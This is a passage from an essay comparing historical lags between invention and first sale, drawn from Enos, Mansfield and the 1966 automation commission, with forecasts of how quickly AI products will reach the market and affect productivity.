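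Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, in regulation, habits and organizations, so an AI that redesigns itself does not remove them. They admit that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

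### Dating the language-model assistant

The language-model assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers requests in ordinary language, is a recent AI invention that has reached the market. It uses the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI began charging developers for access to its GPT-3 language model in 2020, and released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The starting dates below are from Alexander's list of landmarks:

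| Clock starts | Years to first paid use, 2020 | Years to ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | 61–70 | 63–72 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers), 1967 | 53 | 55 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 10 | 12 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 | 5 |

Enos's written rule was to date each of his thirty-five inventions from the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form. By that rule, the AI assistant dates from 2017 at the earliest, since the transformer paper was about translation, not an assistant. The lag to first sale is then at most three years, as short as DDT's. But Enos dated the fluorescent lamp from Becquerel's tube and the gyro-compass from Foucault's gyroscope. If he had treated the assistant the same way, he might have started with the neural networks of the 1950s, giving it the second-longest lag in his table.

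Mansfield's 1991 survey measured the lag from the last academic finding that the product needed. For the assistant, this could be the attention mechanism, which university researchers published in 2014 and which the transformer relies on. The lag to first paid use would then be six years, close to Mansfield's average of seven.

Klein ended the interval only at a product's first break-even year, so by his rule the interval for AI may not be over. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Stanford panel's finding in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way". That finding concerns AI as a whole, so a particular assistant could already have broken even.

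The lag can therefore support opposite forecasts. A lag of three years suggests that the next big idea in AI could be on sale almost at once, and a lag of seventy suggests that nobody now working will see it sold. The short lag is more useful for forecasting because it is measured from something close to the eventual product. Even so, someone reading the transformer paper in 2017 could not have known that the lag before ChatGPT had begun.

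### Three different waits

Forecasts of AI often combine three periods: the wait for the necessary invention, the time from that invention to its first sale, and the time from the first sale to a large effect on the economy. The mid-century lag studies measured only the second.

The figures can't be used to estimate how long an invention will take to arrive, because every case starts with an existing invention. For AI, existing methods may be enough. If an idea is missing, it may be twenty years away, or a researcher may have published it years ago in a paper few people noticed, in which case part of the lag has already passed. An average of past lags gives no reason to favor any of these possibilities over the others.

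A technology can take a long time after its first sale to have a large economic effect. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Computers seemed slow too. Solow, who had sat on the automation commission, later remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The IMF (2025) argues that this disappointment was misplaced, because information technology raised productivity faster than steam had in the Industrial Revolution. If each major technology raises productivity sooner than the last, AI should take less time to do so than electricity did.

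The early figures on AI use show why people disagree about the third period. By August 2024, about two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent after three years. But generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan presents that figure in slides for a World Bank conference, alongside an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

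The comparison with computers also makes AI's adoption look more impressive than it is, because a family had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer, while anyone with an internet connection could try a chatbot for free. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. The first figure mostly counts people who tried it out of curiosity.

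Surveys of doctors give equally mixed evidence. The 76 per cent in the AI Futures Project's reply looks like rapid adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The surveys evidently used different questions or sampled different doctors, so we can't tell from them which side is right.

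According to the guide, nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The low figure had reflected an awkward product more than resistance to the technology. A software update removed much of that obstacle, but few of the others that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will be so easy to remove.

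More recent observers still see modest effects on most people. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" but also the start of a revolution that could take a century. In November 2026 the newsletter How to Think About Technology published a historian's talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, which describes the adoption of generative AI as entirely ordinary. The forecasting review concludes that the data fit either slow adoption or the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity stays flat or falls while companies reorganize, then rises.

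### How long a waiting invention still has to wait

The median lag estimates the wait for a first sale from the day of the invention. For an idea that is already ten years old and still not on sale, the estimate should exclude inventions that reached the market in less than ten years, since they are no longer comparable, and use how much longer the others took.

In Enos's table, 22 inventions reached the market within ten years. The other 13 took 11, 11, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 22, 25, 27, 53, 56 and 79 years. Subtracting ten from each gives further waits of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 12, 15, 17, 43, 46 and 69 years. The middle value is 4, and the mean is 220 ÷ 13 = 16.9. The same calculation at other ages gives:

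| Years already waited | Cases left | Median further wait (years) | Mean further wait (years) | Reached the market in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 8 | 13.6 | 9 of 35 |
| 5 | 26 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 13 of 26 |
| 10 | 13 | 4 | 16.9 | 7 of 13 |
| 15 | 6 | 25 | 28.7 | 0 of 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 23.7 | 2 of 6 |

An invention that had waited ten years was slightly more likely than not to reach the market within the next five. One that had waited 15 years typically waited another 25. In this table, the mean further wait is longer after 15 years than at the start because only the slow cases are left, so an old idea is not necessarily nearly ready.

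The jump from 4 years to 25 is mostly due to chance in a small sample. No invention in the table took between 15 and 21 years, so after the fifteenth year only six slow cases remain. A log-normal curve with the same centre and spread as the thirty-five lags has no such gap, and it gives a median further wait of roughly eight years after either ten or fifteen years.

The result also depends on a few doubtful dates. If the fluorescent lamp's invention is dated to 1926 and the gyro-compass's to 1904, only four inventions remain unsold after 15 years, and the median further wait falls from 25 years to 11. Twelve remain unsold after ten years, with a median further wait of 3.5 years and a mean of 8.9.

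A larger problem is that every invention in the table eventually succeeded. Suppose that for each of the thirty-five there was another invention of the same age that never reached the market. At the start, an invention on the combined list has an even chance of success. After ten years, 13 of the 48 inventions still waiting will succeed, or 27 per cent. After 15 years it is 6 of 41, or 15 per cent. The number of failures is made up, but the chance will also fall on any real list that includes failures, because the successes leave the list when they reach the market. The further waits in the table apply only if the invention is going to succeed, which nobody knows while it is still waiting.

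To use the table for AI, a forecaster also has to date the idea by the same rule as the past cases. A paper that contains one useful principle may be decades from a product, as Foucault's gyroscope was, while a working system that lacks only customers is much closer to one. A forecaster who treats both as ten-year-old inventions will get the same estimate for both.

### What could make AI faster or slower

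Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* counts a delay only from when an invention is technically possible and has a market. After that, more research, faster communication between researchers and a larger market shorten the wait. AI has many researchers, who publish online, and potential customers in nearly every industry. Software can also run on devices people already own. Successful ride-hailing apps, for example, appeared within several years of the first popular smartphones. The essay supports its model with examples but does not measure the effect of any factor, and the model is flexible enough to explain almost any delay.

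AI has a clearer advantage in distribution. Standard Oil of New Jersey took two years to go from board approval to a working Fluid plant. Almost as soon as a new capability exists, an AI company can add it to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. In Mansfield's product-development survey, tooling and building a factory took 31 per cent of the project time. A software company can skip most of this stage, but it would save less than 31 per cent of the time because the stages overlapped.

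However, AI still needs physical plant. Training and running large models takes data centres full of specialized chips, and a company without enough of them has to limit what it sells. AI for factories may also need robots and other new equipment, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it faces more barriers.

Heavy spending should shorten development, as it did for the firms Mansfield studied. It may also shorten the search for a backer, which took about four of Houdry's nine years. In the summer of 2025, the American Defense Department alone signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. In the report on the Stanford panel, Constantin adds that "scaling", or improving AI with more computing power and data, is hitting limits. If so, more money will buy less progress than before. But models continued to improve rapidly in at least some fields, and in May 2026 an OpenAI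 model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

AI can also do some of the engineering. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote 30 per cent of the company's code. *ai is not normal technology* reports that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had written about 90 per cent of its own code by 2026. How much this shortens the lag depends on how much of it is spent on engineering. Lynn's post-war innovations spent an average of nine years in incubation and five in commercial development. If AI had made development three times as fast and left incubation unchanged, the average lag would have fallen from 14 years to about 11. The saving would be larger if AI also found the ideas or showed sooner that they worked.

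The need for reliability can delay even the first sale. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could not let them learn by crashing on public roads. Epic's sepsis predictor seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when used in hospitals. It was already on sale by then, so a lag study would have counted it as an innovation.

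Regulation delays the first sale of products that need prior approval, such as medical devices. For other products, it mainly slows adoption after the first sale. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the Oxford economist Frey points to a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any text written by AI. Frey expects AI's potential to remain limited until courts, insurers, compliance departments and professional norms catch up.

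Companies may also have to reorganize their work before they benefit. Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories, which required organizational changes. He and Kapoor also mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. OpenAI has engineers working with customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. Supporters of rapid diffusion reply, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that very capable systems could learn on the job and solve such problems themselves. There is little direct evidence for this yet, because people have only measured the adoption of less capable systems.

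A new AI method could reach the market much faster than Enos's 8-year median and still take decades to change the economy, because most of the advantages apply before an AI product's first sale and most of the obstacles come after it. But for products that can injure people or need official approval, the lag to first sale could be as long as it was for the older inventions.

### The forecast of 1966

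The members of the automation commission disagreed much as people now disagree about AI. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty commented that automation did "not represent a radical departure from past experience". Walter Reuther and four others complained that the report lacked urgency.

All of them signed a report that used the lag to make a forecast. The commission thought it safe to conclude that most major discoveries that would have a significant economic impact in the following decade were "already at least in a readily identifiable stage of commercial development".

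Lynn's post-war averages explain why the forecast covered about ten years. Commercial development took an average of five years, and the commission allowed another five for an innovation to spread. An innovation that followed this timetable exactly and had a large effect by 1976 must have been in development by 1966.

Real innovations vary, but the word "most" in the forecast leaves room for exceptions. If companies start projects at a steady rate and each takes eight years from the start of development to a large effect, only projects started in the first two years of a decade can have that effect before the decade ends. Those projects account for a fifth of the decade's large effects, and projects already under way when it began account for the rest. New projects would account for more than half only if they took less than five years to have a large effect.

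The forecast seems to have held, although the available cases are a weak test. Green revolution wheat, the oral contraceptive and the office copier all became more important after 1966, but all three had left the laboratory by then. The British review of energy and consumer technologies dates five inventions after 1966, and none of them reached the market before 1980. The microprocessor is the best candidate for an exception. Intel began designing one in 1969 and introduced it in 1971, but its largest effects came after 1976.

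The commission was less accurate about the pace of growth. It thought that technological change might speed up and did not expect a sharp break in the next decade. Instead, American productivity growth slowed markedly from 1973. The slowdown does not count against the forecast about discoveries, because productivity also depends on investment, energy prices and much else.

The forecast was also easy to satisfy. In its chapter on the pace of change, the commission did not name the discoveries it had in mind, so nobody could check whether they were "readily identifiable" in advance. Many projects in development in 1966 must have failed, and a government looking for the machines that would displace workers would have needed to know which projects would succeed.

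A similar commission in 2016 would have had more trouble with AI. Companies were already selling products based on deep learning, so it could have identified neural networks as a technology to watch, but it could not have found the transformer in commercial development because nobody published the design until 2017. Whether missing the transformer would be a failure depends on how one defines a significant economic impact by 2026. Constantin reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gains in American shares in 2025, but AI's effect on productivity is still disputed.
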